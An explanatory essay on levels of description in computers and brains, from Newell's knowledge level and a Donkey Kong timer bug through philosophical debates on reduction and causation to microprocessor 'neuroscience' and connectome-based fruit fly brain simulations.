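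Newell proposed one more level above the symbols, the knowledge level. At this level the system is an agent with goals, a body and a set of possible actions, and it processes knowledge. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People reason this way constantly. If a player wants to keep Jumpman alive and knows that a jump will clear the barrel, an onlooker expects her to make him jump. The onlooker doesn't need to know how the player stores this knowledge, or even whether the player is a person or a program.

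Unlike the lower levels, the knowledge level has almost no internal structure. An engineer can change a circuit's behaviour by connecting its gates differently, but an agent described at the knowledge level has nothing to connect, and its behaviour depends on what it knows and wants. Newell called the level an approximation and did not guarantee how much behaviour it would cover.

A player's knowledge and goals are not enough to predict what happens in round 117. Kosmic beat the round with a bug that lets Jumpman climb where there is no ladder. To use it, a player must move the joystick up and down exactly 24 times a second for about eight and a half seconds, which Kosmic did by entering the moves frame by frame in software. An expert may know all this, want very much to win, and still lose because they can't move the joystick that way. Newell allowed for such cases by adding that an agent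 can take only the actions that are physically possible for it. But an onlooker who knows only what a player knows and wants cannot work out how fast the player's hand can move.

### Size and abstraction

A processor contains an arithmetic logic unit, which contains an eight-column adder. The adder contains full adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording give this series and compare it with the regions, circuits, neurons and synapses of a brain. Each part in the series is physically smaller than whatever contains it.

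A program does not belong in this series, because it is not a larger thing with the processor as one of its parts. The same full adders may work on the timer at one moment and on Jumpman's position the next. Moving from the processor to the program means describing the same machine in other words and leaving out different details. An engineer can describe a single gate in volts or in 1s and 0s, which changes the vocabulary but not the size of the thing described. If she moves from one full adder to eight and keeps using 1s and 0s, only the size changes.

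People confuse the two kinds of level because they often change together. Gates are larger than the transistors they are made of, and moving from one to the other usually also means moving from voltages to bits. The confusion matters more in the study of brains. A researcher who turns from single neurons to whole regions has moved up in size, but she may still be describing the hardware, such as how much oxygen each region uses, rather than what the regions compute. Programs also have parts within wholes, since a long procedure calls shorter ones, but Newell noted that these normally add no levels to his list.

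### Layers that somebody designed

Engineers can move between the levels of a computer because other engineers built it to make that possible. The designers of a gate leave a gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1. They also keep the gate's output well clear of the gap even when its inputs are slightly off, so small errors don't build up. An engineer who uses the gate can then ignore voltages and rely on its logical rule. The facts that the user of a layer can rely on are called an interface. The processor's manual describes another interface. A manufacturer that keeps to it can replace a slow adder with a fast one, and every old program will still run.

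The user of a layer also has to respect the limits of its interface. For example, a gate can drive only a limited number of other gates, and a byte can hold only a limited range of numbers. Newell observed that errors at a low level can spread upwards and cause behaviour that nobody can explain in the higher level's terms. The death in round 117 is similar, although there was no error at the lower level. The programmer's arithmetic approximated what the machine does, and the approximation held for 21 levels of the game.

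A system may have no higher levels of description. Everything has a mass, but Newell pointed out that not every electronic circuit can be described in terms of bits. In an amplifier, the voltage varies smoothly and every small difference may affect the sound, so rounding the voltage to 1s and 0s would discard differences that matter.

Brains evolved by natural selection, with no engineer to divide up the work. Selection keeps whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, whether or not a biologist could describe it separately from everything else. If a chemical leaking from one cell to its neighbours happened to improve the timing of a movement, selection could preserve the leak, whereas a chip designer would remove it as a fault. A description of the brain that mentioned only the signals along its nerve fibres would then miss something the behaviour depends on.

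Brains do have some useful divisions. In 1960 Bela Julesz made pairs of random dot patterns, identical except that a central square in one was shifted slightly to the side. Neither pattern shows anything by itself, but people who view one with each eye see a square floating in space. Marr inferred that the brain can work out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images alone. He also described research on the housefly, whose vision controls its flight through about five fast, independent systems. One makes the fly land when the scene in front of it expands quickly enough. But these divisions are between parts that work side by side, and they do not guarantee that a researcher can describe the brain without referring to its cells.

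Coward (2024) is more hopeful in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*. He observes that designers understand computers with trillions of components, although they could not think about all the components at once. They use a hierarchy of descriptions in which the higher levels are more approximate. They can translate between levels because instructions and the reading and writing of data are the two types of process at every level. Coward argues that selection has organised brains into modular hierarchies too, and that their two basic processes are detecting conditions and recommending behaviour.

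Coward's account of computers fits programs better than it fits gates, which follow no instructions. Newell, by contrast, was struck by how radically the levels differ. In his scheme, an engineer can translate between levels because she can define each one in terms of the one below. Coward would need to show that neuroscientists can likewise translate from a thought to the neurons and back. Natural selection may well favour modules, because they let an animal change in one respect without disrupting the rest, but those modules need not match any description that people find simple.

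An artificial neural network has clean layers only up to a point. It runs on full adders, instructions and lines of code that multiply inputs by weights. Manuals explain all of these, but not the weights themselves. Training sets the weights, and usually nothing in it favours a network that divides into parts with simple jobs. A trained network may still contain such parts if they happen to help it avoid errors, but researchers have to look for them.

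## Whether a higher-level description explains or only summarises

An engineer who knows every gate in a *Donkey Kong* machine, and the state of each one when round 117 begins, can in principle work out everything the machine will do, including Jumpman's death, without using the words "timer" or "level". The programmer's line of code adds no events or effects to those she can already derive from the gates. A sceptic may conclude that the gates fully explain the death and that the line is only a summary, useful to people who can't follow so many gates. Defenders of higher-level explanation reply that the engineer could derive the death and still not know why it happened. Most of the philosophers who have argued about this were thinking of beliefs and neurons, but their arguments apply to computers too.

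### The peg and the two holes

Hilary Putnam defended higher-level explanations with the example of a child's toy in his 1975 essay *Philosophy and our mental life*. As Sober (1999) describes it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, the toy is a board with a square hole one inch on each side and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

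Geometry explains why the peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, too wide for the round hole. The same reasoning covers every rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 inches and 1 inch, whether it is made of oak or steel. A carpenter can also use it to work out what to change, since a cube with sides of 0.7 inches will go through both holes.

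Someone who knew the state of every atom in the peg and the board could derive the same result. Putnam held that such a derivation need not be an explanation, because it buries the relevant facts under irrelevant ones. Lugg replies in *Putnam on reductionism* that the atomic story might still be an explanation, only not a revealing one. Sober also thinks that telling people more than they want to hear is different from failing to explain. He contrasts the atomic story with the claim that the peg fits the square hole because it is green, since the atoms affect the result and the colour does not. If the atomic and higher-level explanations are both true, he says, the choice between breadth and detail is a matter of taste.

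Sober is right that the atoms matter in a way the colour does not, but the choice between the two explanations is not only a matter of taste. A carpenter who asks why pegs of this size never go through the round hole is asking about all such pegs, so a description of the atoms in one oak peg doesn't answer his question. The geometrical explanation is also incomplete, because it takes for granted that the peg is rigid. A child could push a lump of putty of the same size through either hole. Explaining why wood is rigid and putty is not requires a description of their molecules.

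### Fodor on money and minds

Some higher-level laws translate easily into lower-level ones. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan (2021) gives the example of the cooks' law that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and then derive the law.

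Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that economics and psychology are unlikely to reduce to physics in this way. His example is Gresham's law, usually put as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. To reduce laws about money, a physicist would need a physical description that fits every exchange of money and nothing else. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. The description would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include kinds of money that nobody has invented yet. Fodor's argument runs:

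1. To reduce a law to physics, one must match each kind of thing it mentions with a single physical kind, and the match must itself be a law.
2. Things of one economic or psychological kind can differ physically in almost any way.
3. So the laws of economics and psychology probably do not reduce to physics.

Fodor accepted that each payment and each thought is a physical event, but he denied that every *kind* of event is a physical kind. He thought we would need psychology even if neurons were large and easy to see, because neurologists do not sort events into the kinds that psychologists need.

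He could also explain why higher-level laws have exceptions. Several physical states may count as the same cause, and one of them may fail to produce any state that counts as the usual effect. A lower-level science then explains the failure. The programmer's rule for the timer has such an exception at level 22 because of the size of a byte.

Sober answers that someone could show that the law holds in each physical case separately and join the results with "or". He sees no reason why that would not explain the law. It would show that the law is true. But an engineer who proves separately that an adder made of transistors, one made of relays and one made of Tinkertoys all add correctly will still want to know what the three have in common, and the answer is the equation for carrying.

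Sober has a better case in smoking and cancer. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two harmful ingredients, that the first gives smokers a 20% chance of lung cancer and the second a 5% chance, and that a third of smokers inhale the first. The risk for smokers in general is then

⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%.

"Smoking gives people a 10% chance of cancer" is true in this example, but it isn't true of any individual smoker, and it will become false if people change brands. Multiple realisability can't be used to defend this description, because the two ingredients have different effects, whereas a peg has the same effect whether it is oak or steel.

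### Gliders

A sceptic might still say that people impose higher-level kinds on events for their own convenience. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a standard for deciding when a pattern is really there. He prints frames of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots run ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, with a few mistakes, the sender can give the rule and list the mistakes. Ten bits can name any of the 900 positions, so listing nine mistakes takes only about 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, listing them takes more bits than sending the whole frame dot by dot. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

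His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, every cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If the count is three, the cell will be on at the next tick. If it is two, the cell stays as it is, and for any other count it will be off. Here is what the rule does to a group of five cells known as a glider:

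```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell lower and one cell to the right, although no cell has moved. *The Existence of Software* describes this as the motion of a higher-level object.

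A person who thinks in gliders can find the glider's position at tick 400 by dividing 400 by four. It will be 100 cells lower and 100 to the right. A person who thinks in cells must apply the rule repeatedly, and even if she looks only at the block of 25 cells around the glider, she has to work out 10,000 cells and check 80,000 neighbours. But her answer will be right whatever else is on the grid, while the quick answer fails if the glider runs into something, such as an eater, a configuration that destroys a glider in four ticks.

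A higher-level description can reduce the work of prediction much further. One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and eaters. Dennett, using an estimate of around ten trillion cells for such a machine, points out that an observer could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do. Otherwise, the observer would have to follow all those cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

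Watching many gliders would give only a summary of what they do, but the five frames explain why they travel diagonally. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so whatever happened between ticks 0 and 4 must happen again from the new position. The cells therefore explain the law of gliders, which in turn explains why a distant cell came on at a certain tick.

Dennett's standard, that a higher-level description should shorten the description of what it covers, is too weak to separate explaining from summarising. A barometer reading meets the standard because it lets people predict storms, which shortens a description of the weather. But the reading doesn't explain the storms, since pushing the needle down wouldn't cause one.

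### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level properties might be like a barometer reading, which falls before a storm but doesn't cause it, and that lower-level properties might do all the causing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes his argument as the main one used against philosophers who, like Fodor, hold that mental properties are not physical properties even though everything that happens is physical. Suppose a woman is in pain and pulls her hand from a stove.

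1. Her pain depends on a physical state of her brain, and that state is enough to guarantee the pain.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So something physical was enough to move her hand.
3. No event has more than one sufficient cause, except in cases such as two bullets that hit a man's heart at the same moment.
4. Human actions are not all coincidences of that sort.
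5. Being in pain is not the same property as being in that physical state.
6. So the pain, as distinct from the brain state, did not move her hand.

*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) presents the argument as a threat to large-scale properties in general, not just mental ones. If the argument works, the voltages caused everything that happened to Jumpman, and the number 4 in the timer had no effect. Fodor replied to Kim by asking why, in that case, there is anything except physics, and Loewer (2009) took his title, *Why is there anything except physics?*, from that question. Kim concluded that philosophers should give up the fifth premise. But a programmer would find it hard to give up the matching premise about the timer, since the same number can be stored in a chip, in an emulator or on paper.

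The third premise is easier to doubt. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* criticises Kim for never saying precisely what it is for an event to have too many causes. Two bullets are separate things, and either could have missed, but the number 4 and the voltages that store it are not separate in this way. Whether the premise holds also depends largely on what a cause is. If a cause has to push its effect into existence, the idea that the voltages do all the pushing has some appeal. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* contrasts this picture with one on which a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect.

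James Woodward has developed the second picture in most detail. On his account, as Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises it in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, one thing causes another if, in some circumstances, an ideal manipulation of the first would change the second. By this standard the number in the timer is a cause, because changing it from 4 to 80 gives Jumpman time to climb. The barometer does not cause the weather, because moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Dennett gives a similar example of a restaurant that puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will alter the size of the crowd much more reliably than changing the colour of its letters.

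Stephen Yablo added that a cause should be in proportion to its effect. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so "because it was red" is a better answer than "because it was scarlet". Likewise, a slightly higher voltage on one of the timer's wires would still have counted as the same digit, and Jumpman would have died just as soon. The exact voltages are too specific to be the best answer, but they still matter, because a large enough change in one of them would change the number.

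Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's theory really supports Kim. According to Blanchard (2023), his objection is that a proper test of the number would have to change it while holding the voltages fixed, which is impossible. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects this demand because changing a higher-level property also changes what it depends on at the same time. A lift with a weight alarm suggests that he is right, since the total weight sets off the alarm even though nobody can change that total while every passenger's weight stays the same. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Alexander Gebharter has used the mathematics of causal networks to argue for Kim's view.

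Requiring proportion can push an explanation to too high a level. Someone could say that the peg went through only the square hole because it was "in some state that fits only the square hole". That answer is perfectly in proportion to the effect but has almost no content. Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's theory lacks the restrictions needed to rule out such answers.

### How much of the mechanism to include

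In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model in neuroscience explains a behaviour only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model that lacks this correspondence only describes the behaviour, however well it predicts. One model they criticised was of finger movements. When people wag their two index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, they suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. A short equation predicts the switch, but its terms represent the timing of the fingers, not anything in the brain or the muscles.

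Critics took this to imply that every added part improves a model, so that the best explanation of how a calculator adds would be a list of all its transistors. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never meant this. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the exact question. For example, the width of a byte is relevant to why the timer started at 4 rather than 80, but not to why the chip was hot rather than cool.

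Michael Strevens goes further and treats unnecessary detail as a fault in an explanation. He starts from a complete causal account of an event and removes details or makes them less specific, as long as the event still follows. For the peg, this removes the positions of the atoms and leaves only its size, shape and rigidity. He also requires what is left to describe one kind of process, not a list joined by "or", which is one way to stop the account from becoming empty.

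Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend a similar view about mechanisms, using simple patterns of gene control as examples. In one common pattern, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z comes on only if the products of both X and Y are present. Y's product takes time to build up, so a lasting signal to X switches Z on but a brief one does not. A biologist can see this from a diagram of three letters and some arrows, and adding the chemistry of the proteins would only make it harder to see.

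X, Y and Z are real parts of the cell, so this example meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Robert Batterman's disagreement is deeper. Very different fluids behave the same way near their critical points, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Batterman holds that physicists explain this by showing that the molecular details do not matter, rather than by matching the terms of a model to the parts of any one fluid.

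Both sides may be right about different questions. An engineer explaining how a particular calculator adds must know that it carries digits rather than looking up sums in a stored table. Explaining why many different systems behave alike instead requires showing which of their differences don't affect that behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, conclude that a system need not have one true division into parts, and that the most useful level depends on the researchers' goals.

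### A test for higher-level accounts

These arguments suggest four checks on anyone who offers a higher-level account of a system:

1. Change the lower-level details while the higher-level description stays true. The result should stay the same.
2. Change something that the account names as a cause. The result should change as the account predicts.
3. Compare the work. The account should answer the question with much less of it than the lower-level description takes, or cover cases that would otherwise need separate treatment.
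4. Find the conditions under which the account fails. Someone should be able to explain the failures from the level below.

Causal abstraction, which researchers use on neural networks, makes the first two checks mathematically exact. "Smoking gives people a 10% chance of cancer" fails the first check because the risk depends on the ingredient. The barometer fails the second. "It was in a state that fits only the square hole" fails the third because nobody can tell whether a peg is in such a state without first doing the geometry.

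The programmer's line for the timer does well until level 22. She can repair it by adding what she has learned about bytes:

timer = min(80, remainder of 10 × (level + 4) after division by 256)

At level 22 the remainder is 4, which is correct. This one-line description passes the first check unusually well, because it is as true of Kosmic's emulator as of the original machine. It also passes the second, since a lower level number gives the player more time in round 117. Describing the gates would take thousands of lines. But the one-line description is false for a machine with the broken carry wire, and an engineer who wants to know why Jumpman survives on that machine has to look at its gates.

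## Studying a chip and a brain from their complete wiring

Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of brain research to a processor that runs *Donkey Kong* and that engineers understand completely. They had far more data than anyone has about a brain, but they did not find the adder, the circuit that adds numbers. An engineer can look for an adder among the gates because she already knows what one is, but neuroscientists have no comparable list of parts to look for in the brain.

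The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells destroy themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he recalls that researchers in his field were discovering new components of this process almost weekly, and he asks how biologists would explain a radio. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) retells his answer. The biologists would collect a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each and listen. If the radios now made a peculiar buzz, they would conclude that the transistor was necessary for normal sound. They might also grind up a resistor to find out how much silicon and carbon it contained. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, and in Brown's account she would then understand the radio.

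The engineer needs only the diagram because she has studied radios and can recognise an amplifier in it. Studying the chip tests how much a complete diagram helps someone without that training.

### A chip with nothing hidden

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari home console used an almost identical one. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 pieces and worked out from the pictures how 3,510 transistors were connected. Neuroscientists call a complete wiring map of a nervous system a connectome. The group also wrote a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

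Jonas and Kording treated three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each and studied only what the chip does when a game starts up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and did not include the joystick hardware.

They also said in advance what would count as understanding the chip. Lazebnik's standard was being able to fix a broken one. A stricter standard is to describe a part's inputs and outputs so exactly that an artificial part could replace it. They also mentioned Marr's levels, but mostly compared their results with the account of instructions, adders and gates that engineering students learn. A good method should at least point towards that account.

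### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

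The chip's wiring is the same whichever game it runs. The games differ only in their programs, which are stored on cartridges outside the processor. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as full adders, that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Suppose that breaking one transistor loses the carry from the column worth 64 to the column worth 128. If only *Donkey Kong* happens to need that carry before its first picture, only *Donkey Kong* will fail to start, though *Space Invaders* may need the same carry a minute later. A programmer could also rewrite *Donkey Kong* to avoid the sum, and the game would look the same to a player but no longer depend on the transistor at start-up. So although breaking the transistor did stop the game, it is a mistake to describe the transistor's job in terms of games.

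Jonas and Kording suggest a better experiment, in which the processor repeats a single operation at every step. If it did nothing but add, damaging the adder would disrupt it. Damaging the clock or any other part that all instructions need would also disrupt it, but a researcher could identify those parts by repeating the experiment with a chip that only copied numbers.

### Recordings that looked like a brain's

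The other methods involve only observation. In one common experiment, a researcher shows an animal different pictures and plots how fast a neuron fires for each, which gives the neuron's "tuning curve". Jonas and Kording counted a transistor as firing whenever it switched from off to on. They found that some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though none of the five they present has any direct role in setting that brightness. The tuning probably arises because different stages of a game use different colours and different instructions, so a transistor that switches on often in one stage appears tuned to the brightness of that stage's colours.

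They next looked for coordination among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Any two of them were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they switch independently. But a model that assumed this badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Researchers have found the same combination in real neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip also produces it, even though its parts interact very simply.

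Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the combined activity of many cells, so Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over patches of the chip while it started *Donkey Kong*. The averages looked much like brain signals, with rhythms that differed from patch to patch. The balance of slow and fast rhythms was also roughly what some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain keeps itself close to the boundary between order and disorder, though there is no reason to believe that a processor does this. The chip's rhythms are by-products of repeated work, and studying them would reveal little about how information moves through it.

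Neuroscientists also try to work out from such signals which regions influence which. A common method, Granger causality, counts region X as influencing region Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves predictions of Y. On the chip, it correctly identified several connections, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, the register that holds the results of sums. But for *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that in fact work independently, and for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. As with the barometer, prediction is a poor guide to influence, because when two parts respond to a common cause at slightly different times, the activity of one can be used to predict the other's even if they don't communicate. Jonas and Kording could pick out the wrong answers because they knew how the chip worked, but a neuroscientist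 with a similar diagram of a brain usually can't.

One method analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once, looking for a few signals that could be added together in different proportions to approximate the activity of every transistor. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These are real features of the processor, but the clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is computing. A researcher without the list of 25 known signals would also have had to guess what the six meant.

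The analysis of the wiring arguably came closest. A program sorted the transistors around three registers into types by which parts they connect to and how far away those parts are. One type stores digits, two mostly invert signals, and another controls when the registers can use a shared set of wires. All the transistors are physically alike, so these types reflect their places in larger circuits. An engineer would recognise the groups as useful, but the sorting does not show how they work together to carry out an instruction.

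### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording raise the main objections themselves. Brains are noisy, work slowly and do many things in parallel. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution produces different designs than a team of engineers would. The two researchers answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has a few thousand transistors of a single type, it always behaves the same way in a given state, and the simulator allows any experiment. This answers the points about noise and size well.

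Another difference between the chip and a fly's brain limits what the lesion result shows about flies. Engineers designed the processor to run any program, so they had no reason to give *Donkey Kong* its own transistors. A fly always needs to eat, and evolution may well have given it neurons used mainly for feeding. Jonas and Kording note that removing a single neuron can markedly change the behaviour of a worm or a fly. The chip result is therefore a reason not to infer a part's function directly from the effect of damaging it, but it does not show that lesions are as misleading in flies.

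The results of the observational methods carry over better. If a processor can produce tuning curves and rhythms like a brain's, finding them in a brain is not enough to show that they matter to what the brain computes.

The games were also a poor way to probe the chip, as Jonas and Kording admit, since starting up three games uses only a small part of what it can do. But neuroscientists face a similar problem, because no animal behavior uses only one kind of computation. Better theories would also have helped. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have sent chosen numbers into one region and checked whether their sum came out. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using. They recommend testing new methods on chips before trusting them on brains.

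### From a worm to a fly

The first complete map of an animal's nervous system dates from 1986 and covers the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the biologist Gerry Rubin, who joined the mapping laboratory as a student in 1971, recalls that his colleagues had bought a giant computer for the job. After about two years they realised it was far too weak, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

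The finished map left open how the worm's nervous system works. Researchers later measured how activity spreads from neuron to neuron and found that the wiring alone predicted it poorly. One reason is that the neurons also send chemical signals outside their synapses, the contact points between cells that the map records. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues mention this as a warning about their own simulation of a much larger brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

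They worked from the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, completed in 2024, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. To make such a map, biologists stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. A computer traces the neurons through the pictures, and people then correct its mistakes. For the fly's brain this took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

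Shiu and colleagues' simulation is about as simple as a simulation of spiking neurons can be. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to −52 millivolts without input. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, depending on which chemical it probably releases, and in proportion to the number of synapses. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets to −52. The same rule applies to every neuron, and the simulation has only one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse.

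### What the fly's wiring predicted

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis to eat. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. So the result depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on having a large network with the right number of synapses.

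To test the simulation further, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also caused extension. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but because only 14 had any effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92. Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy over all 164 predictions they could test, and 84% without this screen, which is the fairer figure.

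The simulation's surprising predictions are better evidence than its average accuracy. Earlier research had suggested that certain taste neurons, called Ir94e neurons, attract flies to weakly salty food. In the simulation, they inhibited the motor neuron unless the sugar signal was strong. As predicted, activating these neurons in real flies made the flies less likely to reach for a weak sugar solution, but they still reached for a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons made them less likely to reach for even the strong one.

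Another surprise concerned aBN1, a neuron that makes the fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to it directly, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, although the map would lead us to expect both groups to activate it. Recordings from flies matched this result. The second group also connects to three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1, and when the researchers silenced those three in the simulation, the second group could activate aBN1. Inhibition may therefore explain why the second group doesn't normally activate aBN1 strongly, but someone still has to test this in a fly.

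The simulation's failures are also informative. Some neurons apparently make others fire by inhibiting the neurons that suppress them. The simulation can't reproduce this because its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so there is no ongoing inhibition to remove. It also missed the role of a neuron that probably works through neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the map of synapses does not show.

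### The same wiring with different results

The number of synapses between two neurons does not determine how strongly one affects the other. Suppose a neuron receives 10 synapses from a neuron that excites it and 6 from one that inhibits it, and both of those input neurons fire. If every synapse has a strength of 1, the total is 10 − 6 = 4 and the receiving neuron becomes more active. If each inhibiting synapse instead has a strength of 2, the wiring map is the same, but the total is 10 − 12 = −2 and the neuron becomes less active.

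In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing connection strengths by adding information about what the circuit is for. They modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from the map and assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. Then they trained the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of a fly's neural activity.

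Because training can give different results, the researchers trained 50 models and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the cells called T4 and T5 detect motion in particular directions. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, a model still predicted responses to brightness well but responses to direction poorly. Models built only from which types of cell connect to which, without the details for individual neurons, also did poorly.

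The best models also suggest how a T4 cell detects upward motion, and the answer agrees with experiments. Light at the centre of the cell's field of view excites it quickly, while light above the centre inhibits it after a delay. A bright edge moving upward reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downward triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. This explains the cell's behaviour in much the same way that carrying explains addition, and it fits in a few sentences although the model has more than 45,000 neurons.

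But not all 50 models had this solution. In some, the same T4 cells detected downward motion, and in others they had no preferred direction. The upward models, which were correct, did best at the training task, with an average error of 5.297, against 5.316 for the downward models and 5.357 for those without a preference. Such small differences are a weak basis for choosing between opposite accounts of what a cell does. The upward and downward models also differed on two types of cell that inhibit T4, so a recording from one of these types could show which account is right.

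In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one artificial network as a stand-in for a brain with a known connectome. They gave a second network the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and trained it to reproduce the first network's activity. They found that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity, even for networks that perform a specific task. Recordings from a small number of neurons can remove the ambiguity, according to the summary of a talk on this research at World Wide (2024), and their theory helps choose which neurons to record.

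Brains may be easier to study from their wiring than the worst case, because most pairs of neurons are not connected. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The typical correlation between matching units was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. When the researchers also supplied rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every percentage tested.

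### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Google made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, 2026). The map covers more than 166,000 neurons. Press reports of the number of connections range from about 125 million to more than 300 million. The new map includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body along the fly's own pathways.

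Within days, programmers had connected simulations of the map to *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, takes the results as evidence of the map's practical value. Mineault looked at the code of several of these projects and disagrees. The programmer who made the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had been trained too heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, programmers trained a flexible program on top of the fly's network, and in Mineault's words "the connectome is beside the point". A good check would be to shuffle the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did. If the fly still learns to play just as well, we can't learn anything about the wiring from the game.

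The startup Eon Systems has made a larger claim, that it has run a complete emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model is based on Shiu and colleagues' paper, and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body. Outsiders therefore could not check how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring.

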